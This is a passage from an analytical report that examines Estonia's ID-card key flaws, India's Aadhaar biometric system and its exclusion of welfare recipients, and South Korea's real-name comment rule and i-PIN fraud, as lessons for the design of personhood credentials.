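| Early September | Estonia tells the public and restricts access to the certificate directory |
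| Mid-October | The researchers publish a summary, and the police see no reason to suspend |
| Late October | New cards come with a different type of key |
| 30 October | The researchers publish the full method |
| 3 November, midnight | Estonia suspends the affected certificates |
| 31 March 2018 | Last day to renew a suspended card |

The authorities could have revoked all the affected certificates in September. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), which draws on interviews with 41 experts who helped handle the crisis, reports that immediate revocation would have disrupted health services, tax, payments and the government's own document exchange. Estonia decided instead to build a replacement before the attack method became public.

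This was a gamble that nobody else would discover the method first, and attackers could learn from the announcement that there was a flaw to find. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police still had no plans in October to suspend the cards and meant to start updating them in November. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) pointed out that the police also kept issuing flawed cards for almost two months after the notice. People did need a physical identity document during those weeks, but each new card added to the number that would need repair.

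### New keys for old cards

The chips also contained software for elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. Engineers quickly decided to switch to these keys, "mainly due to the lack of alternatives", according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair. They spent most of their time testing the new card software, adapting the update system, and getting service providers' websites to accept the new keys.

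Estonia could already renew cards over the internet. The manufacturer had put a separate secret key into each chip for maintenance, and this key didn't depend on RSA. A renewal worked roughly as follows:

1. The holder put the card into a reader at home and started the official program.
2. The renewal service used the maintenance key to install new software on the chip.
3. The chip generated new elliptic-curve keys.
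4. SK signed certificates for them, and the program wrote these to the card.

A forger who had calculated someone's old private key but did not have the card could not obtain the new one.

Suspension also helped because, unlike revocation, it is reversible. Other countries revoked their certificates, whereas Estonians had almost five months to renew suspended ones. Legal critics have since argued that Estonia broke the rules on electronic identity both by delaying revocation and by letting people use suspended certificates to renew.

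Queues formed at police offices at first, and the authorities gave priority to people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and officials. *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the bank LHV to its customers, advised people to go to a police service centre if remote renewal failed. Without the remote option, 100 clerks working seven hours a day and spending ten minutes on each card would have needed about 180 working days.

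Documents that people had already signed remained valid. Every legally binding signature in Estonia carries a time-stamp, so a holder could prove that the signature predated the flaw's publication.

### What Spain did

Estonia's cards contained less than 0.1% of the affected chips, which the Information System Authority estimates at a billion or more. The authority lists ten other countries whose identity documents contained the chips, including Slovakia, Austria, Italy and Spain.

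Spain's police deactivated the certificates on cards made since April 2015, possibly 17 million of them, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017). That is more than 20 times as many as in Estonia, but far fewer people seem to have depended on them. Estonia's choice was harder because its card was widely used. The same article reports that Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's former president, complained that other countries were keeping quiet about their own flawed cards. A government can keep quiet more easily when its citizens rarely use the electronic part of a card, since few of them will notice when it stops working.

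### Keys made outside the chip

Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had already found a different fault by studying certificates from the public directory. In early 2017 he noticed that two cards had the same public key. Two chips that each choose their own primes should never produce the same key, so somebody must have generated this one outside the chips and copied it onto both.

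*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes several such matches, which allowed the holders to impersonate each other. Parsovs also found certificates in which a manufacturing error had corrupted the public number. A corrupted number is usually no longer the product of two large primes and may be much easier to factor. In one case, factoring the number revealed the whole private key.

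The Information System Authority did not accept his claim without checking it, and confirming the fault took more than a year, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. Cybernetica eventually identified 74,581 cards with keys made outside the chip. Gemalto had set up the machines in police offices to make keys like this, probably to shorten the wait, since a chip can take minutes to generate a key. Somebody could have copied those keys, and a copy works without the card or its PIN. Nearly 12,500 of the cards were still in use when the police announced that they would invalidate them from June 2018, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*.

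The contract required the chip to generate its own keys, but the manufacturer did not comply, and audits missed the breach for five years. Margus Arm of the Information System Authority told Harrik, who wrote about Parsovs's research for an Estonian science site, that an audit cannot find a problem if the requirements are faulty, but the requirement in this case was sound. A simple search of the public directory for duplicate keys would have exposed the breach, much as a few hundred guesses would have exposed eMudhra's weak keys.

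*Estonian electronic identity card and its security challenges* (Parsovs, 2021) collects security incidents from an 18-year period. In 2012 the authorities discovered a flaw in the chips of all cards issued in 2011, but they kept the details from the public, and those details are still secret. A thief needed the physical card to exploit the flaw, so it was less urgent than the one in 2017. Parsovs suspects there may be other incidents that the public has not heard of. Arm now thinks it better "to speak than to hide", because researchers find out anyway.

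Outside researchers seem to find most of the published flaws in this type of hardware. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) lists 26 since 1996. Academics working on their own found 16, independent security companies found five, and manufacturers alone found three. The list overstates the outsiders' share, because manufacturers and testing laboratories can keep their own discoveries private. Švenda, one of the researchers who discovered ROCA, also asked what it would take to test a more recent Estonian card. He could not get its source code, and he could get sample cards only if he agreed not to publish the results.

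### A small customer with few suppliers

The police sued Gemalto for €152 million over the keys made outside the chip, as ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reported in 2018. In a separate suit, they sought about €300,000 for Gemalto's alleged failure to warn them about ROCA, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. Gemalto denied making keys outside the chip, and Gemalto (2018) said the police had abruptly broken off settlement talks. The two sides settled in February 2021 for €2.2 million, less than 2% of the total claimed.

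By then Estonia had changed suppliers. The French company Idemia took over production after 2018 under a five-year contract worth about €40 million, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*. Thales, another French company, bought Gemalto in 2019. Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reports that Thales began producing Estonia's newest cards in 2026 under an eight-year agreement. Estonia's current supplier therefore owns Gemalto, which Estonia had taken to court. A country can replace a manufacturer when a contract ends, but it has few to choose from. Estonia bought less than a thousandth of the affected chips, and a buyer that small has little influence over their design.

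Estonia will soon have to replace keys across the population again. People who use Mobile-ID, a login method that stores keys on a phone's SIM card, must get new SIM cards by 19 May 2027 to meet EU requirements, according to Telecompaper's *Estonian operators upgrade SIMs for new mobile ID standards*. Quantum computers would break the elliptic-curve keys that replaced the identity card's flawed keys in 2017. After recent AI advances in cryptography, the police said that they expected to be ready to issue quantum-resistant cards by 2030 and that existing cards remain secure, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). Thales's cards accept remote updates, but the police are preparing new chips, which suggests that a software update may not be enough this time.

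### Which repairs a personhood scheme could copy

Mobile-ID kept working in 2017 because its keys came from different hardware. An official review quoted in Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) recommended relying less on any one platform. Estonians can now also use Smart-ID, a phone app (Estonian Information System Authority, *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem*, 2025). But Parsovs told Harrik in 2021 that fraudsters were stealing money from dozens of Mobile-ID and Smart-ID users every month by tricking them into approving logins.

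A backup is harder to arrange for Alice's personhood credential. If the tax office gave her a card as well as the credential on her phone, and the two contained different secret numbers, she could open twice as many accounts. Both would have to contain the same number, so a flaw that exposed it on one device would compromise the other. A credential from a second issuer avoids this, but it produces different pseudonyms, so she couldn't use it to get back into accounts she opened with the first.

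Remote updates should be easier than they were in Estonia, since phones install new software all the time and need no card reader. Replacing the secret number would be harder. An Estonian who renewed her card kept her name and identification number, so her bank still recognised her. Alice's pseudonyms are calculated from her secret number, so a new number would change them and sites would no longer recognise her. If a flawed phone chip chose secret numbers from a short list, anyone could try the whole list against her pseudonym at one site, find her number, and recognise her at every other site. She would lose her privacy, though nobody could open accounts as her without the tax office's signature on that number.

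An ordinary renewal would keep both the number and the flaw, but if Alice got a new number, no site would recognize her. Her phone could prove to each site, in zero knowledge, that her old and new pseudonyms come from the same enrolment. The site would have to require this proof from everyone who enrolled before the repair, or banned users could return as new ones. Even then, anyone who had saved the old pseudonyms could still link them.

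Outsiders would also struggle to find such a flaw. Nemec and colleagues could check the keys of about a tenth of Estonia's cardholders because the directory was public, but for other countries they had only a few documents. A personhood scheme can't publish a directory of its holders, so it should let anyone buy the hardware, test it and publish the results. It should also publish the source code of its proof software.

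That software may be the most dangerous thing to share. If every issuer and site uses the same program for zero-knowledge proofs, a mistake in it could let people prove that they hold a credential when they don't. Breaking an Estonian key cost thousands of dollars and had an identifiable victim, but each fake person created this way would cost almost nothing, and having five issuers instead of one would make no difference. Recovery would be simpler than in Estonia, though, because honest holders would still have valid credentials. Sites could fix the program and ask every account for a new proof, which the fake accounts could not supply.

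If two suppliers each provide the hardware for half of all phones, a flaw in one that forces a suspension locks out only half the holders. But a second supplier also adds another chance of a flaw that lets somebody extract credentials and sell copies, which would give buyers access to every site that accepts either supplier's hardware. A tested spare that stays switched off until needed carries less risk. The elliptic-curve software on Estonia's chips served as one in 2017.

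Estonia also had a government that could order the suspension, police offices for people whose renewal failed, and a contract to sue under. A company that runs a personhood scheme in fifty countries would have to arrange all of this in advance, including who can suspend credentials, how quickly it must tell the public about a flaw, and who pays to re-enrol people if the hardware cannot be repaired. The same terms should bind the supplier, since Estonia heard about ROCA from the researchers and not from the company that made its cards.

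## Aadhaar: exclusion and error at the scale of a billion people

Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, has issued more than 1.4 billion 12-digit numbers since 2010, including some to people who have since died. It is the largest attempt so far to enrol every person exactly once, which a personhood issuer would also have to do. The government uses Aadhaar to check who is entitled to subsidised grain, pensions and cooking gas. The check often relies on a fingerprint, and someone whose fingerprint fails may go home without food. When Estonia suspended its ID cards, by contrast, holders could still prove who they were at a police office.

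### How enrolment and authentication work

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the system. UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) counts about 64,000 centres, mostly in banks, post offices and government offices, where people can enrol or update their details. Enrolment works as follows:

1. The applicant gives a name, address, gender and date of birth, with supporting documents. Someone without documents can enrol through a parent or legal guardian.
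2. An operator scans all ten fingers and both irises and photographs the face.
3. UIDAI compares the applicant with everyone already in its central database.
4. If nobody matches, UIDAI issues a number. For adults, the state government now checks the documents first.

Children under five get an Aadhaar number with only a photograph and their parents' numbers. They must add fingerprints and iris scans between the ages of five and seven and again between 15 and 17, and UIDAI can deactivate the number of a child who doesn't.

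To authenticate someone, a ration shop or bank sends UIDAI the person's number along with a fingerprint, iris scan, face image or one-time code from the person's phone. UIDAI compares this with its record for that number and answers yes or no. A variant called e-KYC also returns the person's details. UIDAI handles each check, so it can see which organisation checked whom and when, whereas Alice's tax office never finds out that she joined the forum. An offline option is closer to Alice's credential because a shop can scan a code with UIDAI's digital signature without contacting UIDAI, but the code reveals the holder's name, address and photograph.

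UIDAI had handled nearly 178 billion authentications by May 2026, according to its *Authentication Dashboard* (2026). UIDAI now handles about 100 million a day and is preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

### One applicant against a billion records

Authentication compares a person with one record, but deduplication compares a new applicant with every record. The number of strangers the applicant can expect to match by mistake is:

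expected false matches = people already enrolled × false-match rate per comparison

A false-match rate of one in 100,000 is good for a single iris, but *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that in a database of a billion people, each new applicant would match about 10,000 strangers. Small databases have the problem too. *Janus* (2023), a design for aid agencies, considers 10,000 recipients and a false-match rate of one in 10,000. Each new applicant would falsely match one recipient on average, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agency that trusted these matches would turn away most new applicants.

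UIDAI reduces the error by combining fingerprints and iris scans. In a trial with 84 million people enrolled, about 0.057% of new applicants falsely matched someone already enrolled. At that rate, UIDAI would have to review about 570 cases by hand for every million enrolments, according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*. Dividing 0.057% by 84 million gives a false-match rate of about seven in a trillion per comparison.

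Mathews, in *Biometric identification*, projected this rate to a population of 1.2 billion. The last row of this table extends it to the present number of records:

| People already enrolled | New applicants who falsely match someone | Cases per million applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 84 million | 0.06% | 580 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.8% | 8,200 |
| 1.43 billion | 1% | 9,800 |

False matches become more common as the database grows but genuine duplicates don't, so a match becomes weaker evidence of cheating. On Mathews's figures, about 6% of the matches among the first 100 million people would be false, and 61% among the last 100 million, even with the same scanners. An official who trusted every match would by then be wrong most of the time.

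UIDAI has probably improved its matching since then, so the true figures may be lower. Mathews also appears to be mistaken in concluding that the scanners performed almost six times worse in the field than specified. Multiplying the specified error rates as Mathews describes gives a result a hundred times larger than the paper's, which would mean the scanners did better than specified. This does not affect the projection, which uses only the trial result.

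Deduplication can also miss a real duplicate. UIDAI (2012) put this rate at 0.035%, based on ordinary enrolments, but people who want a second identity may try to look different. *BioBind* (2026) tested a face-recognition model on 98 people who changed their expression, covered part of their face or turned their head. The model missed 1.8% of attempts to enrol again when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and 4.6% when it allowed one in 100,000. A stricter threshold therefore wrongly flags fewer honest applicants but misses more duplicates. Even the stricter threshold would produce 10,000 false matches per applicant in a database of a billion people, so an issuer on that scale needs something more distinctive than a face, such as the irises that the private issuer World ID scans.

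A cheat can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1.8% chance of success, 50 attempts give about a 60% chance of getting a second credential. *BioBind* therefore calls for a limit on attempts.

### False rejections at the counter

An authentication check can fail even when the right person is at the counter. UIDAI slides published by NIST give achievable failure rates of under 2.5% with a person's best finger and under 1% with the best two. Both are far below the failure rate of GOV.UK Verify, Britain's former online identity service. But at 100 million checks a day, a 1% failure rate means a million failed attempts daily.

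Fewer people go without a service than fail their first authentication attempt, because many succeed on a second. According to UIDAI figures up to March 2026, 38% of all authentications used one-time codes or personal details rather than biometrics.

The average failure rate also doesn't show whether the same people keep failing. If everybody failed 1% of the time at random, a second attempt would reduce the failures to one in 10,000. If instead one person in 100 had fingerprints that no scanner could read, the average would still be 1%, but that person would fail every time. Age and manual work wear fingerprints down, so many real failures happen repeatedly to the same people. The rates in the slides also exclude 1.8% of the population, which would amount to about 26 million of today's Aadhaar holders.

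### The Jharkhand experiment

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised grain through ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches the households entitled to it, often because shopkeepers sell it elsewhere. Economists call this leakage. In 2016 Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began giving its shops fingerprint readers to replace paper records. Each household had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration card, and one member had to scan a finger at every purchase.

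Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) measured the effects in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 subdistricts in ten districts received the readers, and used areas still waiting for readers as the control group. Their sample represents 15.1 million people in 17 of the state's 24 districts, according to *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, their reply to critics.

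The readers alone did not reduce leakage. They also made rations more expensive to collect, because people made more trips that ended without grain. Exclusion rose by 2.4%, mainly among households that had not linked a number when the readers arrived. Those households' benefits fell by about 10% on average.

The state still sent every shop its full allotment, whatever the fingerprint reader had recorded, so leakage did not fall. Fingerprints also could not prevent the most common kind of theft. A shopkeeper can hand over 30 kilos, record 35 and ask the customer to scan a finger. The scan proves that the customer was there but not how much they got. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, who criticised the study in the same exchange of articles, argue that there was little identity fraud for the readers to stop.

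### What happened when the state used the records

In July 2017 Jharkhand began reducing each shop's grain deliveries by the amount the shop should still have had in stock, a step called reconciliation. For example, a shop that received 1,000 kilos a month and recorded sales of 800 should have had 2,200 kilos left after 11 months, so the state could stop deliveries for two months. If the shopkeeper had already sold that grain on the black market, the shop would have none for its customers.

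Deliveries fell sharply. In the first month, 66% of the reduction came from leakage and 34% from the rations of legitimate beneficiaries. Over all four months, the split was 51% to 49%. The state then abandoned the policy because it was so unpopular. During the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so this part of the study had no randomised control group. Drèze and colleagues doubt that such a short episode changes their diagnosis of "pain without gain". But Muralidharan and colleagues have good evidence that leakage did fall. The drop was sudden and did not affect sugar, salt or kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. It was also larger in the areas randomly assigned to get the readers earlier. Even before reconciliation began, shopkeepers in those areas expected the bribe for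 a shop licence to fall by 72%, presumably because they expected to steal less.

The authors consider the first month a better guide to the long run because the state later applied its own rules less strictly. The four-month figures are a better guide to what people in Jharkhand went through, and they suggest that beneficiaries bore nearly half the cut. The authors also estimate that the state could have avoided most of the harm by not holding each shop responsible for up to 11 months of missing grain. This estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

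Averages understate how serious exclusion can be for one household. According to Drèze and colleagues, widows, older people and manual workers suffered most. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, reports that more than twenty people in Jharkhand died after ration shops turned them away. It is hard to prove that a refused ration caused a particular death, but the risk to people this poor is obvious.

### Savings and satisfaction

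UIDAI credits Aadhaar with substantial savings from removing "ghost" and duplicate names from benefit lists. Lower spending alone doesn't prove this, because spending also falls when an eligible family gives up on claiming its benefits. In Jharkhand, an official who looked only at deliveries would have counted the entire drop as savings, although a third to a half of it came from people's rations.

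Surveys are much more favourable than the Jharkhand study. One by the consultancy Dalberg in 2019 found that 92% of users were satisfied with Aadhaar. Both findings can be true. If Aadhaar badly failed 2% of people and made life slightly easier for the rest, nearly everyone would be satisfied, but 2% of 1.4 billion is 28 million people. A personhood scheme that reported only average satisfaction could hide exclusion in the same way.

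### Sold logins and copied fingerprints

In January 2018 a reporter for the Indian newspaper *The Tribune* paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, about $8, for a login to an Aadhaar portal. Typing in an Aadhaar number there brought up the holder's name, address, photograph and phone number. UIDAI said the biometric records were safe. A system with tens of thousands of enrolment centres needs many people with logins, and some will sell them, so the reporter got in without anyone having to break encryption.

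Fraudsters also copied fingerprints. Local bank agents in India can pay cash from an account to someone who supplies an Aadhaar number and a matching fingerprint, without a card or PIN. Criminals took prints from property documents that some state registries had put online, cast them in silicone and used the copies to empty accounts.

UIDAI focused its fixes on the scanners. Since February 2023, every fingerprint check has included an image of the finger as well as a list of its ridge features, so software can look for signs of a fake. Newer scanners encrypt and sign each scan inside protected hardware, which makes it harder for a program to submit a stored print. Aadhaar holders can also lock their biometrics when they aren't using them. These measures make a copied print less useful, but victims can't replace their fingerprints the way Estonians replaced their weak keys.

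### The Supreme Court and private companies

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but limited its use. The government could require it for welfare but could not make people link it to their bank accounts. Private companies could no longer demand authentication merely because a contract allowed it. The court also cut the retention period for UIDAI's authentication records to six months.

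Seminar's *Seeing the poor* criticises the court for protecting people's bank accounts while accepting nearly everything the government said about welfare. The criticism is fair, because people who need subsidised grain are the least able to refuse Aadhaar.

Lawmakers have since loosened the limits on private use. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as a voluntary option. Since 31 January 2025, companies in fields such as e-commerce, travel and health have also been able to apply to use it. They have to persuade a ministry that this serves a public purpose, which can be as broad as innovation or "ease of living". IANS reports that more than 600 organisations now use Aadhaar.

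The welfare requirement is expanding too. From 1 October 2026, people need a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas, and Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions whether Aadhaar is still voluntary. A personhood credential could also become mandatory in practice. If enough sites required one, Alice would have to enrol even without a legal obligation.

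### Face checks and the new app

UIDAI introduced face authentication in 2021, and it is now replacing many fingerprint checks. Face authentications rose from 235 million in the year to March 2024 to more than a billion the following year. Organiser's *UIDAI records 231 Crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) reports 283 million in that month. Indian pensioners have to prove every year that they are still alive, and nearly 60% of those who did so digitally that month used face authentication.

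This probably helps many of the people whom fingerprint readers failed. It also spares pensioners a trip, since an ordinary phone can take the picture. But no clerk is present when someone uses a phone at home, so the software alone has to tell a living face from a mask or an AI-generated video. In September 2026 UIDAI released a software kit that lets banks and other businesses run face checks locally, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). More devices will therefore run these checks, and an attacker could target any of them.

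UIDAI's new app lets people share only the details a service needs and update their address or phone number themselves. IANS reports nearly 60 million downloads, equal to about 4% of Aadhaar numbers. Everyone else still depends on older methods, including paper copies, which UIDAI considers the most vulnerable to fraud.

UIDAI's chairperson, Neelkanth Mishra, told a conference that month that the agency is also preparing for people to let AI agents authenticate for them (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*). A successful check would then not prove that anybody was present, just as a personhood credential does not.

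### Uganda and the 800 million

Aadhaar mostly excludes people who already have a number, but in Uganda many people never get one. Uganda is one of eight African countries where less than 70% of people have an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*. The most common obstacles are cost and travel to an office.

Uganda nevertheless made its national card a condition for important services. Researchers at New York University and two Ugandan organisations reported in 2021 that older people had lost a cash grant, and women had lost health care, because they had no card or their card contained a mistake. They needed a closer office, a cheaper way to correct a wrong date of birth, or permission to prove their age some other way, rather than better fingerprint readers.

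About 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many of them are children whose births nobody registered. UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* reports that 2.9 billion people have no digital identity they can use online. That figure is more relevant to a personhood scheme, because a website that accepted only national digital IDs would shut out these people, who are more than three times as numerous as those without official proof of identity.

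### Why every fallback is also a way in

Indian regulations require every organisation that uses Aadhaar authentication to have another way to serve people when it fails. Jharkhand's ration shops had no such option in practice. Andhra Pradesh did better with an earlier system of biometric smartcards for wages and pensions, in which officials had wide discretion to override failed fingerprint checks. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested that system across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people and found that leakage fell and recipients got their money more easily.

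Muralidharan and colleagues think the two states got different results mainly because Andhra Pradesh wanted better service and Jharkhand wanted to save money. The comparison is suggestive but not an experiment, since the states also differed in what they distributed and how. But it shows that a government can reduce theft without refusing everyone whose fingerprint fails.

But an official who can override a failed check for a widow with worn fingers can also do it for an accomplice, or for someone who doesn't exist. Other fallbacks have similar weaknesses. A one-time code lets in anyone who has the holder's phone, and a neighbour who vouches for people can take a bribe. UIDAI slides on suspected duplicates, also from NIST, mention enrolment operators who used their own biometrics to help residents. The operators may have meant well, but the records they created contained the wrong person's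 biometrics, just as fraudulent records would.

Cheats will choose the easiest route. If a tax office scans irises but accepts a letter from people who say they can't be scanned, a cheat only has to forge a letter. But removing the fallback would exclude people who really can't be scanned. UIDAI found that 0.14% of people could not enrol biometrically, and it processes such cases by hand. At that rate, a country of 50 million would have 70,000 of them.

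The office can limit the damage by recording who approved each exception. If most clerks approve two exceptions per hundred applicants and one approves 30, an auditor can investigate that clerk. The office could also require a second signature once a clerk has approved 20 exceptions in a month. If it had 500 clerks, those acting alone could then create at most 10,000 false credentials a month, even if all were corrupt. Genuine applicants above the limit would have to wait for the second signature but would not lose their place.

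A personhood issuer needs tighter control over exceptions than a ration shop. When a ration is wrongly approved, the state loses one household's grain for one month, but someone with a false credential can open accounts at every site that accepts it until it is cancelled. The issuer could make credentials granted by exception expire sooner, but then disabled and older people would have to renew more often than others. It should also keep the exception out of the proof that sites see, or a forum could tell which members had failed an iris scan and refuse them.

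## South Korea's real-name rule for online comments

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea used its national identification number to control who could comment on large websites, whereas Aadhaar is used mostly to control who can collect benefits. The South Korean rule is the closest precedent for requiring people to verify that they are human before joining a public discussion. Unlike a personhood credential, it required sites to identify each commenter and keep a record.

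### A number that worked as a password

South Korea registers its residents under a 1962 law. Websites came to use the 13-digit registration number to check who people were, according to SPRi, a Korean software-policy institute. According to *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data*, the first six digits give the date of birth, the seventh the sex and century of birth, and the next four the birthplace. The twelfth separates people who would otherwise share a number. The last is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the other twelve.

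Someone who knew only a woman's birthday therefore had at most 100,000 numbers to try, and far fewer if they also knew where she was born. This mattered because websites used the number to authenticate people as well as identify them, as *On the Guessability of Resident Registration Numbers in South Korea* (2013) explains, so a stranger who entered her name and matching number could pass as her.

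### What the 2007 rule required

South Korea first required identity checks in 2005, on forums about elections. Pressure for a wider rule grew after several cases of online harassment. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had published her identity and were asking about her relatives.

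From July 2007, large sites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. The rule first covered news sites with at least 200,000 daily users, and portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. A site that ignored an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

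A commenter typed in a name and registration number, and a credit-rating agency confirmed that the two matched. The commenter could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record while the post was up and for six months afterwards. Investigators could ask for this record, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by switching off uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea.

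### Thirty-five million users

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times reported at the time that the two sites together had 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million. The hackers took names, usernames, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, along with encoded registration numbers and passwords.

Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. This is only partly fair, because Cho and Kim point out that most large sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up before 2007. But the law did require sites to keep identity records they might otherwise have deleted. Within weeks of the breach, the government said it planned to drop the rule.

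By 2014, thieves had stolen the identification numbers and personal details of an estimated 80% of South Koreans, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Security Affairs' *South Korea need to overhaul the national ID system*. *South Korea at a crossroads with ID card, data theft losses* (Dissent, 2014) reported that the government said it might have to give everyone over 17 a new number, which could cost billions of dollars. Estonia could replace its weak keys without changing anyone's identification number, but in South Korea the number itself was the secret, so every bank and public office that had stored it would have needed the new one.

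### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

The news site Media Today and three people who wanted to comment anonymously challenged the rule. On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously declared it unconstitutional. The judges accepted that reducing abuse and defamation was a legitimate aim, and they rejected the claim that the rule was censorship, since no official examined what people wrote. But they objected to the burden it imposed and how widely it applied.

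The Court found the rule unnecessary because police could usually trace an offender through an internet address, and victims could have a post removed and sue. An offender could avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but it was just as easy to get around the real-name rule with someone else's number.

The Court also found that the rule applied too widely. It covered every subject all year round, on sites chosen by their number of daily users, which could not be estimated accurately. If a post stayed up permanently, the record of its author was also permanent. People unsure what the law prohibited would probably say nothing. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post.

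There was little evidence that the rule helped. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks that the regulator did not count as public forums.

In 2022, however, the Court upheld by five votes to four a similar requirement for message boards run by public bodies, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

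### Whether people behaved better

Researchers disagree about whether the rule reduced abuse. The earliest study cited here, *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010), compared messages on one community portal before and after the rule took effect. Insults became less common in replies but not in the posts that started a discussion. People also wrote less and deleted more. The study covered only ten days on each side of the rule's start, so it could not show whether these changes lasted.

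Cho and Kim followed two political forums for longer. One, on a portal, allowed nicknames, while the other, on a newspaper's site, already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began, and did the same for the previous summer, when the rules had not changed.

| Forum | 2007, before the rule | 2007, after | 2006, first 60 days | 2006, next 60 days |
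|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, whereas it had risen over the same weeks a year earlier. This suggests the rule had an effect, but a change of this size can also happen by chance or because the news is calmer. Swearing on the real-name forum had fallen by a similar amount in 2006 with no new rule.

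Heavy posters accounted for much of the improvement, but those who had sworn before the rule did not swear less afterwards. The improvement may therefore have come more from a change in who was posting than from people changing their habits. Posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 a day in the first three weeks but later recovered.

Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the two weeks before the April 2012 election, when some sites had already stopped verifying commenters' identities. Abusive words appeared in 18.1% of comments on sites that still verified identities and 11.5% of comments on sites that did not.

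The comparison is weak evidence that identity checks make people ruder. Only five of the 26 sites still verified identities, and they did so by choice. On those five, 71 people wrote nearly half the comments. Among people who commented no more than three times, the gap was much smaller, at 15.4% against 12.6%.

The rule may have reduced abuse a little, but nobody has shown a large or lasting effect. The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). All these studies also understate how much identification could matter, because many users had already given their registration numbers when they signed up. The 2007 change mainly reminded those users that they could be traced.

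A site can also discourage abuse without collecting anyone's name. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) studied a site that began showing each user's past comments. Malicious comments fell, but so did comments overall. Alice's forum could likewise show the past comments posted under her site-specific pseudonym.

### 750,000 false identities in a weekend

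The government had already created a substitute for the registration number, called the i-PIN. It was a username and password that let people prove their identity to websites without giving them the number. The National Election Commission explains that people could cancel and replace an exposed i-PIN, but not an exposed registration number.

From February 2013, the law restricted websites' collection of registration numbers, and more sites turned to the i-PIN. By 2015, a site that collected the numbers without legal authority could be fined up to 30 million won. A few years earlier, that had been the maximum fine for failing to verify commenters.

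Enrolment was the weak point. An applicant for an i-PIN had to enter a name and registration number, which thieves already had for most of the country, and then pass a second check by phone, payment card, certificate or personal visit. Lee and Ahn (2015), in *A Study of the Improvement Method of I-pin Mass Illegal Issue Accident*, describe how criminals got past these checks:

- In a case from 2010, they used prepaid cards and phones registered under false names. The issuers then stopped accepting cards as proof.
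- In a case from 2014, they sent text messages that installed malware on people's phones. The malware intercepted the confirmation codes, so the victims never knew that somebody had enrolled in their names. This produced about 600 i-PINs.
- In 2015 they skipped the second check altogether. By altering the data that a browser sent to the government's enrolment site, they made the site behave as if an applicant had already passed.

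The 2015 attack produced 750,000 i-PINs, nearly four a second, between 12:30 a.m. on Saturday, 28 February, and 9 a.m. on Monday. YTN reported that the requests came through 2,000 computers in South Korea. All the i-PINs were based on the same certificate and password, so a limit of one i-PIN per certificate could have stopped the attack almost at once. No system monitored for unusual activity, according to Lee and Ahn.

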